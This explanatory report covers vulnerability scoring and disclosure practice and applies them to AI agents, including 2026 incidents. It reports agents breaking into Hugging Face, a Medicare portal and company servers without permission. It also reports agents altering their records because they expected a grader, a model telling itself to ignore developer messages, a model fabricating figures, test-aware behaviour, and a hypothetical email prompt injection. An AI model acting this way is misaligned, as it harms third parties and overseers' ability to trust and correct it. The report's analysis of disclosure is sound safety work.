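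The tools also give conflicting results. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic model called the Exploitability Index on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024. Any two agreed about as much as they would by chance, and only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is natural, since a severe vulnerability may not interest attackers. The more practical problem was that CVSS put over half of the vulnerabilities in its top three groups, while EPSS put only four in its top three.

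Koscinski and colleagues also found that fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities added to the KEV catalogue had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before being added. This is a harsh test, because exploitation is rare and a good forecast of a rare event will usually be low. Over 22% had no EPSS score at all before being added, which is more worrying.

### What CVSS leaves out for agents

Suppose an analyst scores the hypothetical agent that deletes a stranger's files in one run out of 50,000. There is no attacker, so the analyst has to treat an ordinary task as a network attack requiring no privileges or user interaction. Integrity and availability losses are high, and the damage affects somebody else's system. Version 3.1 gives the maximum score of 10.0 if the analyst rates attack complexity as low, and 8.7 if the analyst rates it as high because success depends on conditions outside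 the attacker's control. No base property lets the analyst distinguish an agent that deletes files in every second run from one that does so in one run out of 50,000.

This makes sense for attacks. If an attack works once in 50,000 attempts, the attacker can write a program that keeps trying. But nobody deliberately repeats an accidental deletion, so the damage it does depends largely on how often it happens.

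Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment that analysts can use to lower a score when they lack confidence in a report. FIRST's example for the lowest confidence level is an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce. The agent's failure is hard to repeat, so this adjustment would lower its score from 10.0 to 9.2. That is unhelpful, because being hard to repeat also makes the failure harder to fix.

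FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) dropped that adjustment and added a property for attacks that depend on particular conditions and may need several attempts. The property has only two values, "none" and "present", so it still can't express a failure rate.

Severity scoring partly accounts for the permissions that owners grant. One owner may let the agent read a single folder, while another lets it delete anything on a company's servers. The published base score is the same for both, but each owner can adjust it for their own system. Few private owners are likely to do this, and the accounting firm can't do it for them because it doesn't know what permissions the agent had.

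CVSS version 4.0 also covers some harm to people who don't use the product. The firm's lost files count as damage to another system, and an owner can record a risk of physical injury. But FIRST leaves financial losses and the number of affected customers outside CVSS, and it has no place to record the number of runs.

EPSS and the KEV catalogue are harder to adapt because both depend on attackers' behaviour and on CVE entries, which most behavioural failures don't have. A list like KEV of failures known to have harmed someone would still be useful. Each entry would need one well-documented case, but no estimate of how often the failure happens. SSVC could also work if its designers replaced the question about exploitation with one about harm already observed.

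### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) specifically for agents. It released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

OWASP's scoring system starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. The scorer then rates ten amplification factors, properties of an agent that can make a weakness more dangerous, and combines them into an Agentic AI Risk Score. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for measures that reduce the risk. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a blog post about an earlier draft, lists autonomy, non-determinism (the tendency to act differently in the same situation), tool use and changing identity among the properties.

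AIVSS covers accidents as well as attacks. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent with broad permissions misunderstands an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, which holds everything on the disk. Something similar happened to the accounting firm's folder.

AIVSS supplies some of what CVSS lacks. It rates tool use, which covers part of what the agent can do, although two owners can grant the same tool very different permissions. It builds on CVSS 4.0, so it also includes that version's treatment of damage to other systems. Its rating of non-determinism partly accounts for the fact that the same agent may behave well on one run and badly on the next. But that rating can't replace a measured failure rate, because one agent might delete files once in 50 runs and another, equally unpredictable, once in 50,000. None of the four properties in the blog post concerns the number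 of runs.

### One failure in 50,000 runs

Responders can get a more useful number, the expected failures per day, by multiplying the failure rate by the number of runs per day. The hypothetical agent fails once in 50,000 runs and runs 200,000 times a day, so it would fail about four times a day.

By contrast, an obscure agent might delete files in 1% of its runs but have only five owners, who each make 20 runs a day. It fails 500 times as often per run as the popular agent, but it causes only one deletion a day. Its owners will also notice the problem sooner, because each sees a failure about every five days, while an owner of the popular agent sees one about every 2,500 days, or nearly seven years.

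Over a year, about 1,360 of the 10,000 owners would have at least one failure, but only about 100 would have two or more. Nearly all the affected owners would therefore have just one, which they could easily blame on their own instructions or a faulty disk. Many wouldn't learn of it at all, because the victims are often outsiders.

Only someone who collects reports from many owners and victims can see the pattern. If every failure led to a report, a single office would receive about four a day. If victims reported only 1% of failures, it would receive one every 25 days. If those reports were spread evenly over the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, each would receive one about every 300 days.

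Sparse reports also make it hard to notice when an agent starts failing more often. If an update doubled the failure rate, then with 1% reporting the office would go from an average of 1.2 reports in 30 days to 2.4. Even without any change in the agent, there is a 12% chance of getting three or more reports in that time, so three reports might be a false alarm.

The office also needs to know how many times the agent ran, because four reports a day could come from 200,000 runs of a fairly reliable agent or 400 runs of a very unreliable one.

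The right priority also depends on who is deciding. An owner might reasonably accept one deletion every seven years, especially with good backups, but for the volunteers who maintain the program, four deletions a day are an emergency. SSVC's separate decision trees handle this difference better than a single score for everyone.

### Testing a fix

A hundred successful runs would be almost no evidence that the maintainers had fixed the problem, because the old version would also have passed all hundred runs 99.8% of the time.

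If there are no failures in n independent runs, the statistical "rule of three" lets us conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p falls to 5% at about n = 3/p.

For a failure rate of p = 1/50,000, n is 150,000 runs. The old version would average three failures in that many runs and would have none only about 5% of the time. The time needed depends on who does the testing.

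| Who tests the fix | Runs per day | Time for 150,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 20 | 7,500 days |
| A laboratory making one run a minute | 1,440 | 104 days |
| A laboratory with 100 such agents | 144,000 | 25 hours |
| All 10,000 owners | 200,000 | 18 hours |

If 150,000 runs produce no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is now below the old one. To show that it has fallen to less than a tenth of the old rate, the owners would need 1.5 million runs without a failure, which would take seven and a half days. If one run failed during the test, the fix might still have helped, but the owners would need about 237,000 runs in total, instead of 150,000, to show that the rate had fallen at all.

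The 18-hour figure also holds only if every owner has installed the fix and somebody notices and reports every failure. If only a tenth of owners have installed it, the test takes seven and a half days. If everyone has installed it but people report only 1% of failures, the test takes 75 days, because the other 99% would look like successful runs.

### When runs aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that each run has the same chance of failure, whatever happens in the other runs. Agents can easily break this assumption. If a laboratory repeats one harmless task 150,000 times, it learns very little about other tasks. The failure might occur only when a folder has an unusual name that the laboratory never tried.

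Shared prompts cause a similar problem among real owners. Suppose owners copy popular instructions from one another, so that runs come in groups of 100 that either all fail or all succeed. Then 150,000 runs amount to only 1,500 independent tests. If none fails, the owners can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, which is 100 times higher than the limit they wanted. Testers should vary the tasks, files and instructions, and count each group of near-identical runs as one test.

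A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem, because if it behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is evaluating it, even 150 million successful test runs would be no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary work. This is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and some of them altered their records.

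Running the fixed version on owners' ordinary tasks avoids most of this problem, although any failures would then harm real people. The maintainers would also need to know how many times it had run. Each copy of the program could send them a daily count without sending the owner's files or instructions.

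## Disclosure rules and who must be told first

The maintainers of the hypothetical agent could need months to confirm a fix, and until then anyone who knows about the failure must decide whom to tell. People in computer security have argued about this since the 1980s. Coordinated disclosure, a private report followed by later publication, developed for cases where an outsider finds a weakness in a company's product and the company is slow to act.

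### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a weakness usually reported it to the vendor or discussed it on closed mailing lists for trusted administrators. Vendors often left it unfixed for a long time, because customers who hadn't heard of the problem didn't ask for a patch. CERT/CC put little pressure on vendors in its early years, because it normally kept a weakness secret until the vendor had a patch.

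In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members published full details of security weaknesses, often with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that administrators needed the details to protect their systems and that vendors responded faster to public embarrassment than to private letters. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay. Several worms had just spread through Microsoft's products, and Culp thought published attack code had helped the worms' creators.

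By then some people were seeking a compromise. In 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a first message. That October, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a weakness 45 days after the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

In February 2002 Steve Christey, who had helped design CVE, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake submitted a draft called *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the IETF. Under the draft, a vendor would acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the problem within 30, while the finder kept the details private. Christey and Wysopal withdrew it after IETF members objected that the organisation should standardise internet protocols rather than people's conduct, but the phrase "responsible disclosure" stayed in use.

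Many researchers disliked the term "responsible disclosure" because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, even if the vendor had ignored them. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published a Windows weakness five days after reporting it, saying that Microsoft wouldn't commit to a date for the fix. The next month Microsoft began to use "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead, which is now the standard term. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for vendors, was published in 2014 and revised in 2018. It covers how to receive reports and publish advisories but doesn't set a disclosure deadline.

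The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, including Google's own. The team has changed its rules several times.

| Year | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor releases a patch |
| 2015 | Allow 14 more days if the vendor has a patch scheduled |
| 2020 | Wait the full 90 days even if the patch comes early |
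| 2021 | If the patch comes within 90 days, wait another 30 days before publishing details, so users can install it |
| 2025 | As a trial, announce within a week of each report which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline ends, without technical details |

The 2025 change was meant to help companies that build on other companies' software. These companies often learned about a weakness late and were slow to pass the fix on to their own customers. With an early announcement, they know to expect a fix.

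### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who set a company a deadline to fix a flaw may be threatened with legal action. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare system at a hacker conference. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, follow the company's rules and avoid harming users. Since May 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main American hacking law, although companies can still sue.

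These promises fit research on a model's behaviour less well. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that AI companies could suspend researchers' accounts for provoking harmful outputs, and asked the companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do this in good faith. Agents involve more parties, so someone testing the hypothetical agent with all three developers' models, a popular tool and a rented server might need such a promise from five organisations.

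A safe harbour wouldn't have covered the break-ins of 2026 either. It protects people who deliberately test a system within agreed limits, but the agents had no permission to test the systems they entered.

### AI-found weaknesses and the 90 days

AI tools create reasons both to lengthen and to shorten the deadlines. Volunteers need more time because they receive more reports. In late 2025 the maintainers of FFmpeg, a program for processing video, complained that Google's AI tool was reporting weaknesses to them with a 90-day deadline but no patches. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after receiving too many worthless ones written by AI. Similar complaints came up at the CVE forum in July.

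If an AI company reports 100 weaknesses at once to a volunteer who can fix two a week, the volunteer will have fixed about 26 after 90 days. A company that keeps to a 90-day deadline for publishing will then disclose the other 74 unfixed. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it would set no deadline by default for weaknesses it finds in other organisations' software, partly because it expected AI to find more of them. This takes pressure off volunteers, but also off companies that could easily fix weaknesses quickly.

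The argument for shorter disclosure deadlines is that if one AI tool can find a weakness, an attacker's tool probably can too. Attackers can also use AI to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed, so users have less time to install it. A single deadline can't suit both an overworked volunteer and a large company. It would be sensible for finders with large budgets to send a tested patch with the report.

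### The argument for a deadline

The argument has three premises:

1. The vendor can fix the problem, and users can install the fix.
2. Until then secrecy protects users, because attackers can't exploit a weakness they don't know about.
3. Without a date the vendor would delay, because a fix costs money and customers can't complain about a weakness they haven't heard of.

If all three are true, the finder should tell the vendor privately and set a date.

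The first premise is usually true of ordinary software. On the second, Ablon and Bogart estimated in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that other people made public about 5.7% of a stock of secret weaknesses within a year. At that rate, a secret would very probably last 90 days. A Harvard study from the same year found a much higher rate of rediscovery, and both studies predate today's AI tools.

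The best-known evidence on the third premise is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare when vendors learned of a weakness, when it became public and when they released a patch. Some weaknesses became public before the patch, while others stayed secret until it was ready. The study used a hazard model to estimate the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch would do so at a given moment. Disclosure raised this chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level.

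For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and vendors responded faster to severe weaknesses. The main result also held in a second data set.

This is good evidence that publication speeds up patches, but nobody chose at random which weaknesses to publish. People may have published some of them early for reasons that also affected how fast the vendor worked. The study also measures the effect of publication itself, while a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication. Project Zero's own figures are more relevant to deadlines. Vendors took about 80 days on average to fix its reports in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. But there was no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

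### When the failure has no attacker

Secrecy gives much less protection against the hypothetical agent, which deletes files by accident and would delete just as many if nobody had heard of the problem. A 90-day embargo would mainly protect the vendors' reputations. At four harmful runs a day, about 360 would occur during the embargo. A public warning on the first day would prevent about 90 of them if it persuaded a quarter of the owners to block deletions.

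The first premise is also weaker. A developer can retrain a model to delete files less often, but can rarely show that it will never delete any again. If the rate fell by half, there would still be two deletions a day, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had met its deadline. A more useful deadline would cover something owners can do themselves, such as requiring approval before every deletion. Vendors could often publish that advice within days, long before anyone knew the cause.

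A disclosure deadline also has less effect when no vendor controls every copy. The volunteers can release a new version, but each of the 10,000 owners still has to install it. If one of the models is open-weight, its developer can publish a better one and ask people to switch, but copies already downloaded will stay the same. The three developers may also each assume that the fault is in somebody else's part and that the deadline doesn't apply to them.

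Vendors can warn the public about many behavioural failures immediately, as long as the warning doesn't help people cause them. For example, a vendor could warn that an agent sometimes deletes shared folders when its owner asks it to free up disk space. Owners could then make backups or take away the agent's permission to delete. The warning would be little help to an attacker because the failure is so rare.

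A prompt that reliably triggers the failure is much more dangerous to publish. Suppose a sentence makes the agent delete a folder in nine out of ten attempts. An attacker could hide it in an email to 1,000 owners whose agents read their mail and cause about 900 deletions in an afternoon, more than the accidental failure causes in seven months. The usual reasons for secrecy apply to that sentence, so the finder should give it to the vendors privately and set a date for disclosure.

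A warning about an agent's tendency to misbehave can't always be separated from the details of how to trigger it. An attacker with an AI tool might start from the published tendency and find a reliable prompt within hours. But if the warning leaves out the kind of task involved, owners won't know what to avoid. Outsiders also can't check the claim without seeing some evidence, and a developer that dislikes it can deny it. A coordinator could help by examining the full trace in private and confirming the tendency in public. Project Zero already announces that a problem exists without disclosing its details, although its announcements give users no advice.

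### When the developer is the first to know

All the disclosure rules described so far assume that an outsider knows about a problem and a company needs to hear about it. In several of the 2026 incidents, however, the developer discovered from its own records that its agents had entered someone else's system, and the victim didn't know.

Breach notification is a closer precedent. In 2003 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when an intruder had obtained their personal data, and many other governments followed with similar laws. The duty falls on the company because it knows about the breach, and the people it tells can then change their passwords or watch their bank accounts. But a company that reports a data breach is usually a victim itself, while an AI company that reports a break-in by its own agent is admitting that it was the source of the intrusion.

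The victim sometimes finds out first. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face got in touch. Smaller organisations that monitor their systems less closely can't be relied on to do the same.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that after having trouble finding the figures, the model got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI found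 no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the government documents that most of the dates below come from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, is the source for the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and for the first contact with OpenAI.

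| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and notify the Australian Signals Directorate |
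| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| By 24 September | The prime minister has told the public |

The email came 83 days after the break-in, with both dates in Australian time. Many reports date the break-in to 18 June, which is correct in universal time and in California. The common figure of 84 days counts from that date to the email's Australian date. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the break-in for the first 54 days. It found the activity while reviewing billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack, then waited at least another 29 days.

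The email went to an inbox where the public can report security vulnerabilities, which staff checked once a day. Under OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company generally uses the recipient's own reporting procedure when it finds a vulnerability in someone else's product. That is good practice for a vulnerability, but the email also reported a break-in, which a public tip-off inbox isn't designed to handle urgently. Services Australia's staff also dealt with the vulnerability first, by checking whether it existed. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have saved several days.

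The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If the agency believed the email, it had less reason to change those credentials.

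The apology covered three other Australian bodies. Agents used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of Victoria's health department. A model obtained configuration data and logs from the crime statistics office in New South Wales through a public tool. Agents failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't think this last case met its criterion for disclosure.

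OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves its models stored copies of web pages instead. It believes its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff immediately. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

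### Gemini and the outside laboratory

Google's case also involved the security company Irregular. In May 2026, Irregular was testing Gemini models in a hacking exercise when the models got onto the open internet and broke into three companies' servers. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes this to Irregular apparently misconfiguring the test environment. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies.

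The public learned of this in mid-September, about four months after the test. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Those two months presumably start when Google found out. Before this disclosure, Google was one of the only AI laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

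Irregular was running the agents, so it was their owner in the sense used here, while Google was the developer. Either could reasonably have expected the other to contact the three companies. A testing contract could settle this by requiring whichever party notices a break-in first to notify the victim and the other party at the same time. The victim might then be notified twice, which is much better than not being notified at all.

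### Finishing the investigation or speaking early

OpenAI said the delay in Australia occurred because it wanted to give the agencies a full account and needed time to investigate. Companies have sound reasons to wait, because reconstructing what an agent did is hard and first impressions are often wrong. A company that reported every suspicious visit would also raise many false alarms. The Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, might have spent days investigating downloads that any member of the public could have made. Companies also have self-interested reasons to wait, since an early admission can attract lawsuits and bad press.

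Even an incomplete notice lets a victim change its credentials, close the hole and save its logs, which many organisations delete after a few weeks or months. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least 29 days about a weakness that anyone on the internet could have exploited without a password. The agency couldn't fix it during that time because nobody had told it. The delay would have been a serious problem even if OpenAI's agent had done no damage.

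Despite the wait, the email's account of the credentials was inaccurate. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies informed as it learned more. A first notice could contain only the time of the visit, the system involved, the network address the agent used and a phone number for questions. It should separate what the company has confirmed from what it hasn't yet checked. An agency told that nobody has yet checked whether credentials were taken would change them, but an agency told there is "no evidence" that they were might assume it doesn't need to.

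Telling the victim before the public would resolve much of the disagreement. There was a good reason not to publish the Medicare weakness before the agency had repaired it, but no comparable reason to keep it from the agency. Victims may also prefer not to be named in a public report. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, and it hadn't named them by late September.

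### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After outsiders revealed the DseWiki case in September, OpenAI promised clearer rules for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It published the resulting document, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer and will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes an investigation, but security, legal and disclosure obligations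 can delay the details.

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. This addresses a real concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees had said executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. But the appeal goes to the same executives, so it would be of little use if they wanted silence.

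OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email addresses and then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Agents also uploaded files to public hosting sites without permission. The reports mostly describe tendencies, so other developers can look for similar behaviour in their own models. OpenAI presented them as observations from the previous six months, but the earliest incident dated from the previous October, so the reports were not especially quick.

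Cases that affect outsiders go on the slowest track. If the Medicare break-in had counted as a minor investigation, 12 business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent the email. Because it involved a third party, it would probably have gone onto the track for larger investigations instead. A longer wait before publication is defensible when a victim's system is still open to attack, but the published time limits are for telling the public, and the victim needs a separate and much shorter deadline.

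OpenAI can also change a voluntary framework whenever it likes. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that expanding existing transparency laws would be a more durable solution. OpenAI said neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed a European code of practice with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

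Private owners have no disclosure process. Suppose one of the 10,000 owners reads a trace and finds that the agent wiped a shared folder at an accounting firm. The folder's location may well identify the firm, so this owner could be the only person who knows both what happened and whom to tell. If the owner sends the firm a short message that day with the time of the run and the name of the folder, it might arrive before the firm's next backup overwrites the last good copy.

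## Coordinating many vendors on one problem

An owner who warns the accounting firm helps one victim, but the other 9,999 owners still run the same agent. To make the agent safer for everyone, the volunteers, the three developers and perhaps a tool provider have to work on the same failure at the same time. Security teams face a similar task, which they call multi-party disclosure, whenever one flaw affects products from several companies.

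### How one flaw gets into many products

Most programs contain code that other people wrote. If a library (a reusable piece of code) has a flaw, the products that include it usually have the flaw too. Products can also share a protocol, the rules computers follow when they communicate. A weakness in those rules affects every vendor that followed them, even if each wrote its own code. Companies also sometimes adopt the same design idea, such as a technique for making processors faster, without sharing any code.

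FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) uses the terms upstream for a vendor that supplies a component, downstream for one that builds it into a product, and peer for vendors at the same level. News of a vulnerability may not get from one vendor to another in any of these relationships. The developers of a free library have no customer list, so they often don't know who is downstream. Peers may not realise they have the same problem, or may keep quiet to gain an advantage over a competitor.

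One of FIRST's examples is httpoxy, a weakness in the way many web servers pass information to programs. Somebody discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked how many similar products had it. People investigated widely in 2016, after an exploit turned up in the wild, and the weakness received 14 CVE identifiers.

### Whom to tell before publication

Each organisation that joins an embargo can leak the secret. Suppose each has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 5 organisations, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 it is 64%, and with 150 it is 95%. The 2% figure is invented, but *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), a report for CERT/CC, also concludes that embargoes fail more often as they get larger and longer.

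Vendors can leak a weakness without bad intentions. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes vendors that quickly fix their own product in public while others are still working on theirs. Some release a fix without mentioning the weakness and assume it is still secret, although the patch itself can reveal it.

Leaving a vendor out also puts its customers at risk, because they have no fix on the day everyone else publishes, and the other vendors' patches may show attackers what to look for. Including everyone takes a lot of work, since vendors accept reports in different ways. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, mentions vendors that insist on their own web form, others that use a bug bounty company or ordinary email, and operating system makers that want encrypted messages sent to a particular mailing list.

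As a compromise for large cases, FIRST suggests announcing that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. On 28 April 2016 the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Downstream vendors and users had five days to find their affected systems and schedule staff to update them.

### Four cases

| Case | Who knew early | How long the secret held | Who was left out |
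|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | A small group of experts, then the main DNS vendors | About three months until the patches, and 13 days more for the details | Most network operators |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, OpenSSL and a few other companies | 17 days after Google wrote a fix | Yahoo, Amazon and most makers of Linux systems |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Chip makers, then large software and cloud companies | Seven months | CERT/CC, the American government and many smaller cloud companies |
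| AMNESIA:33, 2020 | Several response teams and the vendors they could identify | Until the planned date | Vendors nobody could identify |

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A server looking up a name attached a number between 0 and 65,535 to its request and accepted the first answer with the same number. An attacker who guessed the number could send people to a fake website, but a wrong guess normally meant a long wait, because the server stored the correct answer. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately, by requesting one made-up name after another in the same domain.

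On 31 March a group of 16 experts met at Microsoft to plan a response. They chose a fix that made a second number in each question random, so an attacker had to guess among as many as four billion combinations. The fix also didn't reveal Kaminsky's trick. Many vendors released it together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate before a conference in August, but on 21 July one of them published a good guess and a security company accidentally confirmed it.

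FIRST notes that the DNS program djbdns had used the fix since 1999 and that people had recommended it on public mailing lists. Many other vendors adopted it only after seeing a practical attack. This suggests that vendors may also be slow to address rare behavioural failures in AI agents, which are much harder to demonstrate.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone read data from a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Google told OpenSSL about it on 1 April 2014, and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently a few days later. CERT/CC calls the outcome a coordination failure. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected that news of the flaw had leaked and quickly published, so fewer vendors had fixes ready than might otherwise have. Cloudflare had already protected its servers, but Yahoo had to rush to protect its own.

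Meltdown and Spectre came from a design idea shared by processors from several vendors. To save time, these processors predict which instructions they will need next and start on them early. They discard the results of wrong predictions, but the traces left behind can reveal another program's secrets. Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. They had to publish six days early after observers noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code. CERT/CC learned of the flaws only when the public did, and its first advisory recommended replacing the processor, which hardly anyone could do.

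In the AMNESIA:33 case, the security company Forescout found 33 weaknesses in four free networking libraries for small devices. More than 150 vendors had used the libraries in products such as cameras, printers and industrial sensors. One company might put a library into a chip, a second might build the chip into a module, and a third might sell a camera containing the module under its own name without knowing that the library was inside. Some vendors had also changed their copies, so they couldn't simply switch to a new version of the original. News of the weaknesses didn't leak early, but many devices probably never received a fix.

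Several of the world's largest companies kept Meltdown and Spectre secret for seven months, helped by ample engineering staff and a strong common interest, so keeping a long secret doesn't depend only on having a small group. Heartbleed came out early because of a second discovery, and Meltdown because of visible patches. Both could have happened even if every participant had kept its promise. The hypothetical agent is most like AMNESIA:33, because the program is free to copy and nobody knows where all the copies are.

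### Six events, 32 states and 70 histories

*Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) presents a model for judging how well such cases went, based on six events.

| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor becomes aware of the vulnerability |
| F | A fix is ready |
| D | Users have deployed the fix |
| P | The public becomes aware |
| X | An exploit becomes public |
| A | Someone observes attacks |

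A vendor has to know about a problem before it can prepare a fix, and the fix has to be ready before users can install it, so the vendor's side of a case has four stages: unaware, aware, fix ready and fix deployed. Each of the other three events has either happened or not, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states.

A history is an order in which all six events occur. Of the 720 possible orders, only 120 have V before F and F before D. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* adds two simplifying assumptions. If the public learns of a vulnerability before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterwards. If an exploit becomes public before the vulnerability does, the public learns of the vulnerability immediately afterwards. Only 70 histories meet all these conditions.

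Householder and Spring list 12 desirable orderings of events, such as a fix being ready before attacks. The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, has all 12, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, has none. In the best history, the vendor learns of the vulnerability and users install a fix before anyone else knows.

### Telling skill from luck

Some good results are likely even without coordination. To estimate how likely, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* assumes that every event that could happen next is equally likely. The first event can be the vendor learning of the vulnerability (V), the public learning of it (P), the publication of an exploit (X) or an attack (A). If P or X comes first, the vendor finds out before attacks can occur. Attacks therefore precede the vendor's awareness only if they come first, so by chance alone the vendor learns before the attacks 75% of the time.

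Getting a fix deployed before the public knows is much harder. The vendor has to become aware, prepare the fix and get users to install it before P or X happens. Each step has a one in three chance of coming before both, so the chance that all three do is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 3.7%.

The measure of skill compares the observed share of cases with the share expected by chance:

Skill = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

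A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports that Microsoft fixed 2,694 vulnerabilities between March 2017 and May 2020, and had the fix ready before the public knew about the vulnerability in 2,610 cases, or 96.9%. Chance would give 11.1%. Microsoft's score is therefore (0.969 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111), or about 0.965.

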